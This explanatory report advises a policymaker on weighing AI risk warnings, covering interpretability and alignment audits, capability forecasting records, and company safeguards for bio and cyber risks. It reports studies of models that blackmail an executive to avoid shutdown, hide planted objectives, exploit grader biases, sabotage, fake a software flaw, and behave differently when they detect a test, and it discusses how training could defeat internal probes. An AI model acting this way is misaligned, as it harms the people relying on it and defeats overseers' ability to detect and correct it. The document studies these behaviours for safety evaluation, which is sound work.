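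In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, combined interventions with a new tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the words the model produces then or later, and averaged this over 1,000 texts. Apart from a rescaling step, the lens gives every word in the model's vocabulary a score:

word scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

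Here *h* is the set of activations, *J* is the average effect, and *W* is what the model itself uses to convert its final activations to words. The highest-scoring words are those the model is disposed to say at some point, even if it never says them.

The team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which an AI assistant reads emails revealing that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the patterns for 28 words and fragments related to tests and fiction, the model said it was in a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

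A minister would learn from this that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test, but not entirely, because the altered model still declined to blackmail anyone in 167 runs. The claim could be wrong if removing the patterns had disturbed something else, so researchers often disrupt an unrelated part of the model for comparison. In another experiment, the team disabled components that seemed to relay the lens's words within the model. The rate at which the model reported an idea the researchers had inserted fell from 54 to 9 per cent, but disabling random components did not reduce it. The minister should ask for such a comparison whenever a warning is based on an intervention.

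### Searching for a planted flaw

Researchers can calibrate these tools by planting a flaw in a model and asking others to find it. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes three ways to search for a hidden aim: tracing it to the training data, interacting with the model, and examining the model's internals. Developers call such a search an "alignment audit", although it examines the model, not how someone reached a result.

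In the best-known test, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to believe that the automatic graders used in AI training had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Teams that did not know the model's objective then tried to discover it, some with access to the model's internals and others only to its responses. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Amodei adds that some teams used interpretability tools productively.

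With only four teams, it is hard to separate the value of access from the skill of the people who had it, and the same people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer. The teams also knew something was wrong with the model, so the test is evidence about how often such searches find a real flaw, but not about how often they wrongly report one in a sound model.

Gurnee and colleagues later applied the Jacobian lens to the same altered model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23, but never in a version without the planted objective. But the researchers knew which words to look for. A team that didn't know would have had to pick them out from ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

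Sheshadri and colleagues made the exercise repeatable by using an AI investigator instead of people. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, across 56 models and trained the models not to confess. The investigator had ten guesses per model. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 58 per cent when another AI system also wrote many varied passages for the model to continue. This was the most successful tool tested, and it does not need access to the model's internals.

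Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models given the more effective training against confession. An intervention meant to make models more honest reduced the overall rate to 22 per cent, because the models often admitted to faults they did not have and the investigator followed up these false admissions. A minister should therefore be wary of a report that a model "confessed" after an intervention.

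The investigator sometimes had the right evidence and still missed the answer. One model cheated at programming by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might do better. But flaws that researchers plant may be easier to find than those that develop in ordinary training, because planting them changes a small and recognisable part of the model.

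A test for false alarms has to include harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own methods on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated investigator identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. This is encouraging, but a method that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear these two a quarter of the time. The saboteurs were also not trained to hide their aims, so the result supports trusting an all-clear only for open sabotage.

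### When the tool is itself a trained model

Some newer tools describe activations in sentences. An activation oracle, for example, is an AI model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its answers can express ideas that a list of single words cannot, such as a suspicion that the user is an examiner. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that these tools have an additional risk of confabulation, meaning they may produce a plausible description that has no basis in the activations.

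The minister would then have to worry about two opaque models. If the oracle reports that the model under test is hiding something, researchers can confirm this only if they have another way to find out, which is the experimenter's regress again. In one method, the model decodes its own activations, so a flaw in the model could affect both the activations and how they are decoded.

Researchers can partly check an activation oracle by testing it on models with planted flaws, because they know the right answer. In the *AuditBench* experiments, activation oracles were among the best internal tools and improved on chat alone for 8 of the 14 behaviours. Researchers could also give an oracle meaningless activations to see whether it still gives a confident explanation. Neither check would establish that the oracle works on a new model with an unfamiliar kind of flaw, but a laboratory that has done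 neither should not base a warning on the oracle's output.

Sparse autoencoders are trained networks too, and an AI system often names their features. The Jacobian lens avoids most of this difficulty because researchers calculate it directly from the model. But it reads only concepts with one-word names, which account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations beyond what random patterns would explain.

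### Is internal evidence independent of behavioural tests?

Evidence from a model's internals is most useful when it would not fail for the same reason as a behavioural test. A model can give a wrong answer on purpose, but it may have much less control over its activations. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that training suppresses outward signs more easily than internal ones. That advantage could disappear if developers trained a model to pass their own probes, because the training would reward whatever the probes failed to detect.

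The two kinds of evidence still have a lot in common. Researchers often record activations during the behavioural tests, so an unrealistic scenario can mislead both. The same developer usually chooses the model version, runs the tools and decides what to publish. Researchers may also use behaviour to label the examples that train a probe. If they train a probe for deceit on answers that looked deceitful, they may have labelled the most successful deceptions as honest.

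In the earlier example of 100 models, once some models failed on purpose, 6 of the 78 that the hacking test cleared were dangerous, including 4 that had hidden their skill. Suppose a probe for deliberate failure catches three of those four and wrongly flags a tenth of the other models. The probability that a cleared model is dangerous then falls from nearly 8 per cent with the hacking test alone to about 4 per cent with both methods. But if the probe's labels came from the models' answers, and it flagged the four no more often than the rest, the probability would stay at nearly 8 per cent.

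Even the good probe does little to catch the two models that the test missed for other reasons, such as weak prompts. Internal evidence can be useless against one cause of error even if it is independent of another, so the minister should ask which cause a particular tool addresses.

Other researchers can check the technique itself. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on a model that anyone can download, which is evidence that the method works. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects outside experts' views of the research, including those of two neuroscientists whose theory inspired much of it, and can help readers judge the interpretation. But to corroborate a particular reading from an unreleased Claude model, someone else would have to examine that model.

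### Motives and abilities

Most of these findings are about what a model is trying to do or conceal. Interpretability tools currently provide much less evidence of what a model can do, which is the subject of a capability warning. A feature for computer intrusion might be active because the model is reading about an intrusion, which would not show that the model could carry one out. Amodei hopes a future scan will reveal a model's dangerous knowledge and its strengths and weaknesses, but none of the tests described here measured those.

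Findings about motives are also easy to over-interpret. In the blackmail scenario, the lens showed "leverage" and "murder", yet the unaltered model attempted blackmail in none of its 180 runs. A model probably has to represent the idea of blackmail to understand a story about it. Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "secretly" in a model that later learned to cheat at programming, but the words were already there when it had only been trained on documents about cheating, so they may have partly reflected what the model had read.

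Internal evidence is more convincing when the behaviour is already visible and the question is whether it was deliberate. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find a flaw in some software. When the model failed, it inserted one to present as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it decided to add the flaw, before the model had written anything about deception. This supports the view that the model was being deceitful rather than confused. But this is one of a handful of case studies, which cannot show how often the same words would appear during an honest mistake.

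### How developers use internal evidence before release

Anthropic searched Claude Opus 4 for hidden aims during pre-release testing. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes this search and notes that such work takes researchers a lot of time, which is one reason the company has tried to automate it.

By 2026 Anthropic was also using internal evidence to correct its behavioural tests. According to Apollo Research, it estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was aware of being tested without saying so in 6.5 per cent of cases, and that the model mentioned being tested in only 0.8 per cent. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. The estimate is a reason to doubt a clean result, and suppressing the signs gives some idea of how different the result might have been if the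 model had not recognised the test.

A correction of this kind could reverse a release decision. In the joint study by Apollo and OpenAI, o3's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when researchers removed remarks about testing from its written reasoning. In a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such remarks. A company with a limit of 20 per cent would have passed o3 with its original reasoning in the first comparison and failed it with the edited reasoning. Companies should therefore decide before testing which figure they will use.

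### Amodei's bet and Nanda's doubts

In April 2025, Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. He gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Part of his argument for interpretability is that nobody can catch a model having deceitful thoughts, so the case for AI deception rests on theory, which some people find compelling and others laughable. He also feared that very powerful AI might arrive before the tools were ready. He did not want governments to require companies to examine their models this way yet, because it was unclear what such a law should ask for, but he did want companies to disclose how they use interpretability in testing.

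Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was much more doubtful a month later. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argued in a personal capacity that current kinds of research will not produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise". He still thought the tools worth developing as one defence among several. His objection especially weakens claims that a model is safe. Researchers may find evidence of deception, but to prove its absence they would have to know that they had not missed it, and nobody can say whether understanding 99 per cent of a model would be enough.

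In the discussion of Nanda's post, one reader suggested running only the 99.9 per cent of a model that people understood. Another replied that existing explanations account for no more than 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts they try to explain. Nanda added that a part people seem to understand could still carry hidden information, for example in the exact strengths of its features.

Amodei and Nanda could both be right. Amodei predicted that tools would find most problems, while Nanda denied that they would find deception in a superintelligence with high reliability. A tool that found most problems would be very valuable for warnings, but if it found nothing, the system might still be dangerous. Nanda also rejects the idea that behavioural tests are good enough alone. He concludes in his post that internal and external methods together would be more robust than either alone.

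Nanda has since moved further from his field's original ambitions. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, reports Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda called himself a "big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, he explained that his team had stopped trying to understand models completely and now chose work it could test on practical tasks. One of his examples was Anthropic's use of simple interventions against models' awareness of being tested, which had worked better than more complex methods.

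Anthropic's research has made progress towards Amodei's goal, but Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have reached it. They consider the lens a useful addition but do not say that monitoring with it would be enough, because a well-practised behaviour might bypass the activity it reads.

An accurate finding may still not persuade anyone outside the laboratory. One reader of Nanda's post doubted that people could convince others that a model was deceptive without evidence from its behaviour. Another disagreed, arguing that bioengineering concepts would look suspicious in a model that was writing a cake recipe. Such concepts might look suspicious, but the minister would have to trust whoever had named them. The laboratory would do better to use the finding as a lead. If a probe suggested that a model was failing hacking tests on purpose, testers could try to get it to produce a working exploit,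 which government specialists could run without having to trust the probe.

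## How accurate have predictions of AI capabilities been?

A minister can judge forecasters by their record without seeing their methods, but only if the forecasts are precise enough to score and numerous enough to rule out luck.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, events given a 30 per cent chance should happen roughly 30 per cent of the time. Calibration alone is not much use. Suppose 3 of the next 10 AI models can break into a replica of a hospital network. A forecaster who gave every model a 30 per cent chance would be perfectly calibrated, but would not help the minister decide which models to restrict.

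The *Brier score* also measures how well forecasters tell the cases apart. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The forecaster who said 30 per cent every time would score 0.21. One who gave the three dangerous models 80 per cent and the other seven 10 per cent would score 0.019.

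A short record of success is weak evidence that a test is reliable. If a laboratory's test has flagged all 20 of the dangerous models it was tried on, its miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, because a test with that miss rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing as well. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 dangerous models without a miss, and the limit would apply to the next model only if it resembled the earlier ones.

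Few AI forecasters have published even a modest record of their accuracy. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. However, the review chose both the questions and the grades, and a hit rate of 48 per cent could reflect either poor judgement or bold predictions.

### Test scores

Forecasts of scores on standard tests are the easiest to grade, because the results arrive within months. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores that any AI model would reach by the end of 2025. Many were early in AI careers, and most expected rapid progress.

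| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, where 1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were good, given that the best FrontierMath score was 2 per cent when the survey began. The least accurate forecast was on hacking, which matters most to the minister. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores, so they were partly predicting what companies would disclose.

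Panels of established experts have been further off. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached the score expected for 2030. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast for 2026 was therefore too low by only about three problems.

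The panel also forecast METR's 80 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the rise that the panel expected by December had happened in under three weeks.

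In an earlier tournament, in 2022, superforecasters put the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and subject experts put it at 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI did win gold by then. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute scored 38 questions from that tournament and found the two groups about equally accurate overall, so the minister cannot avoid such errors by choosing one kind of adviser over the other.

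Most of these errors were underestimates, so if a panel says that no model will reach some score for three years, the minister should allow for the possibility that one will reach it much sooner. But one burst of progress can make every forecast from the same year too low, so several misses may be little more informative than one.

### Where does the trend start?

Forecasters often extend a past trend instead of relying on judgement, and METR's time horizons are the trend they use most. Their forecasts depend heavily on which years they include. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the series for tasks that models complete half the time. The last two columns below are calculated from its doubling times.

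| Data since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to go from 8-hour to 160-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 28 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 19 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 13 months |

A laboratory could use real data either to alarm the minister, by starting the trend line in 2024, or to reassure the minister, by starting it in 2019. The recent years are more relevant if AI development has changed, but they contain fewer models, so a few unusually good ones can change the slope. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026), predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies can no longer rapidly increase the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The two forecasters in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) instead shortened their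 estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. While models were crossing the easier range, their progress would have seemed to speed up even if they were improving steadily.

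Extending a trend can also produce forecasts that are far too cautious. One team measured how long a task models could do without writing out their reasoning, known as the no-CoT time horizon. From data up to April 2026, the team made a median forecast that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. The team's paper *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) estimated that the horizon for Astra, which OpenAI released that September, was probably 15 to 40 minutes.

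In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR had already struggled to give GPT-5.6 Sol a single figure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A trend based on tasks that a computer can mark may therefore be a poor guide to performance on other work.

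### Real-world abilities

In biology, forecasters have underestimated AI models' test scores and overestimated what people could do with the models. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median answer was after 2030, but when the researchers ran the comparison, they found that models had already matched the team. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent on the test, while virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions chosen to suit their expertise.

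In one study, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices with laboratory work. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, and randomly assigned some of them to use AI models as well as the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the results, as described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12 per cent would complete all three tasks with the internet alone and 27 per cent with AI. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. Virologists were the furthest off, predicting 30 and 40 per cent.

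Those percentages represent about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. Still, a minister who hears that a model outperforms virologists on a test should not assume that it can turn a beginner into a virologist.

Software has a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR-style estimates with company data on real research tasks. He calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The test-based estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster.

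Performance on real work is also rising quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on those of four to eight hours. The rate varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing some kinds of code. Naam's figures are a good reason to discount forecasts based on tests, but they do not show that progress has stalled.

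Some forecasters have underestimated AI's real-world effects, such as the near doubling of Anthropic's pace of progress, which METR attributed mostly to AI. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

It is hard to know how far off the forecasts were, because the minister and other outsiders cannot check the result any more than they could check the forecasts. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam adds that two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs.

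### Grading a whole scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65 per cent as fast as in the story. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. The best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, below the predicted 85.

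The grade depends on the averaging method. The group averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A plain average gives 75 per cent and the median gives 84. Coding time horizons grew at the pace of the group's original model, but at only 66 per cent of the pace shown on its published graph, which contained an error. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall grade to between 70 and 90 per cent, but also dropped some older predictions, including those of mid-2025 test scores. These choices may be justified, but someone other than the forecaster should make them.

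Even so, this record is much more useful than a vague warning that AI is moving fast. It supports the group's forecasts of revenue and coding more than its forecast of superintelligence, because the predicted date for superintelligence has not arrived.

Long-range forecasts can also change a lot before anyone can grade them. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the typical forecast for the arrival of the first general AI system moved decades earlier between 2020 and 2023, to the early 2030s. At least one of the 2020 and 2023 forecasts must be badly wrong, but nobody will know which until such a system arrives or the early 2030s pass.

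### When a warning prevents the harm

Forecasts of actual harm have almost no track record, because the worst harms are rare. In the biological risk study, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI gained certain abilities. The chance of a decade without such an epidemic would be 97 per cent at the lower rate and 86 per cent at the higher one, so ten years without one would do little to show which rate was right.

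Researchers sometimes use a company's own risk ratings as a substitute for observed harm. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median respondent gave OpenAI a 60 per cent chance of raising its risk level for hacking, 65 per cent for autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three levels rose. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent each time, though three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy. The ratings also reflect OpenAI's judgement of a danger, and they would have risen whether or not anyone was harmed.

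Acting on a warning can also prevent the event that would have confirmed it. Suppose a source gives 50 warnings of attacks and 20 are correct, but precautions stop 15 of those attacks. Only five attacks occur, so a critic concludes that the source is right 10 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 40 per cent. A much worse source that was right about only five of its 50 warnings, all of them ignored, would have the same record.

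To tell these sources apart, the minister needs to know how well the precautions worked. Attacks that the precautions blocked would be evidence, and so would attacks on organisations that took no precautions. The claim about capability would be even easier to score, because restricting a model's release does not affect how it performs on a replica network.

Forecasters can help by giving one probability if people act on the warning and another if they don't. The experts in the biological risk study did this, lowering their estimate from 1.5 to 0.4 per cent if companies adopted safeguards and sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen orders. But only one of the two forecasts can be checked against what happens. The AI Futures Project now makes its forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. This makes clear what it is predicting, but if governments or companies slow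 development, a missed date will no longer count against its forecasts.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too, and they have improved rapidly. In 2026, one won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to anyone. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the bots it followed in three earlier cups finished 37th, 23rd and 33rd, though they faced hundreds of people in the first two cups and more than a thousand in the third.

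Other comparisons are less favourable. Metaculus (2026) set ten professional forecasters against the leading bots on 99 questions from early 2026, and the professionals narrowly won. ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes questions from prediction markets and gives each forecaster the current market price. The institute claimed in July that AI had matched superforecasters. But Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten the market price. A system can therefore score well by staying close to that price, but unprecedented dangers usually have no market price.

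The questions also differ from the minister's. A typical question in the Metaculus contest asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that most of the ForecastBench questions settled so far are short-range. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in finding fault with ForecastBench, but this claim is easy to verify.

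Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that a good average score can hide exaggerated forecasts of rare disasters also applies to AI systems. If an AI system forecasts 3 per cent whenever the true risk is 1 per cent, its Brier score worsens by only 0.0004 on average, one-fiftieth of the 0.02 by which GPT-4.5 trailed superforecasters. Yet a minister who acts on risks of 2 per cent or more would act on the exaggerated figure but not on the true one.

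The minister could still ask a system with a good forecasting record about the ordinary parts of a warning, such as how many hospitals will install a security update within a month. These questions resemble the ones it has forecast well, and the outcomes are known soon enough to add to its record. Similar forecasts from several systems about the catastrophe itself are weaker evidence than they seem, because the systems probably learned from much the same text and may all repeat the same published guess.

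## What did leaders do with such warnings in 2025 and 2026?

It was mostly company leaders who acted on the main AI warnings of 2025 and 2026, in response to tests by their own staff. Unlike the minister, they could question the testers. Everyone else had to judge from published scores whether the danger was real. The 2025 warnings were mainly about biological weapons, and the 2026 warnings were mainly about hacking.

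### Precautions against biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had not applied to any earlier model. According to Ho and Berg of Epoch AI, this level is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use weapons such as a pandemic virus.

Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections. Its policy required them both for models that reached the danger threshold and for models that the company had not established were far enough below it. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to make something like Covid or a more dangerous flu.

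In one of the trials behind the decision, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. The result was below 2.8, but the company thought it was too close to that limit to rule out the danger.

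That caution was reasonable, because each average had a margin of 13 percentage points. If both averages were off by that much in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. The other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.8 at which Anthropic would start to treat a model as dangerous, but 0.72 on another. Every participant in the planning trial made at least one critical mistake.

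Outsiders could read these scores and thresholds when the model came out, but they could not repeat the trial. Anthropic ran software that scanned requests and answers and blocked a narrow range of weapons-related content. It also introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems, which would make it harder to steal the model's very large files unnoticed. These measures used some extra computing power and occasionally blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic could relax them if later tests were reassuring, and it gained practice in running them before it was sure it needed them.

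OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated the agent as "High" risk for biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that its previous models had already been close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could together cross it even if none looked important alone. Comparing each model only with the one before could miss this.

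The company had let outsiders test the agent before launch. Eight people from SecureBio found it roughly as capable as the older o3 model on most tasks but better at those that required gathering information from many sources. On ten very hard biology questions, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. But SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison was likely to favour the agent. The agent also seemed to change during some of the other tests, giving quick answers instead of investigating at length, and its scores fell. Testers who choose their own questions still depend on the developer to keep the product the same during testing.

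OpenAI also asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and others with laboratory experience. They were less worried about beginners, who would still need practical skills. They also found errors that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

Fortune (2025) reported that the agent's safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and having experts review those the system flagged. One OpenAI employee said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without them, although nobody could say for sure that it was dangerous.

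### What happened in the laboratory

The best independent evidence came in February 2026, when *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the full results of Active Site's trial with 153 novices. Forecasters had expected the trial to show a large benefit from AI.

The trial ran from June to August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of experience with the relevant techniques. They had 39 sessions of four hours each and no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. They had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

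The main outcome was whether someone kept human cells alive, assembled pieces of DNA and produced a harmless virus. Four people succeeded with AI and five without it. These success rates, 5.2 and 6.6 per cent, had surprised the forecasters, but the difference could easily be chance. The scorers did not know which group had produced each sample, and the researchers had registered the main outcome in advance, so they could not pick a more convenient one afterwards.

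Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

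With so few people finishing, the trial would have had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success, and only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling. Suppose a minister had thought it equally likely that AI tripled the odds or made no difference. If the trial had the usual 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the lack of a significant result should reduce the minister's probability of a tripling from 50 to about 22 per cent. If the minister had instead thought a doubling and no difference equally likely, the probability of a doubling should fall only to about 40 per cent.

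The trial was also not entirely independent of the AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the company as a co-sponsor of the forum's study. The funders could comment on the design but did not control it, and the blind scoring left them little room to influence the result.

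These results don't support the fear that mid-2025 models could enable beginners to make viruses, but they don't refute the companies, since neither had claimed that its model could do this. The trial included Opus 4, with its safety filters off, but apparently not ChatGPT agent. It tested novices, whereas OpenAI's specialists had worried more about people with laboratory experience. It also left out the difficult work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which an attack would also require.

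Anthropic had run an eight-person laboratory trial in 2024 and found no benefit from AI. Everyone did surprisingly well, which suggested that hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many people thought. The larger trial supported this for the cell task but not for the other two. A minister who had relied on the 2024 trial would have underestimated how hard the work is.

### Claude Mythos Preview

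On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave access to selected companies and open-source developers through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could start fixing important software before similar models became widely available. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve met bank chiefs about the threat the same day.

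Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) claimed in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws 181 times, while Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. The test omitted the browser's sandbox, a protection that a real attacker would also have to defeat. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to build complete attacks was one of the main reasons for restricting it.

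Outsiders could check very little of this on the day. Over 99 per cent of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Specialists could examine a few that had been fixed, including a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker remotely crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. These few were good evidence that the model could find flaws experts had missed for decades, but not that it had found thousands.

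The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and other sceptics doubted the announcement. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, complained that the model's 244-page system card gave no count or list of newly discovered flaws and no false-positive rate. These were fair objections to the headline number. The launch post did report one partial check, in which outside contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of them.

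### Proving possession without disclosure

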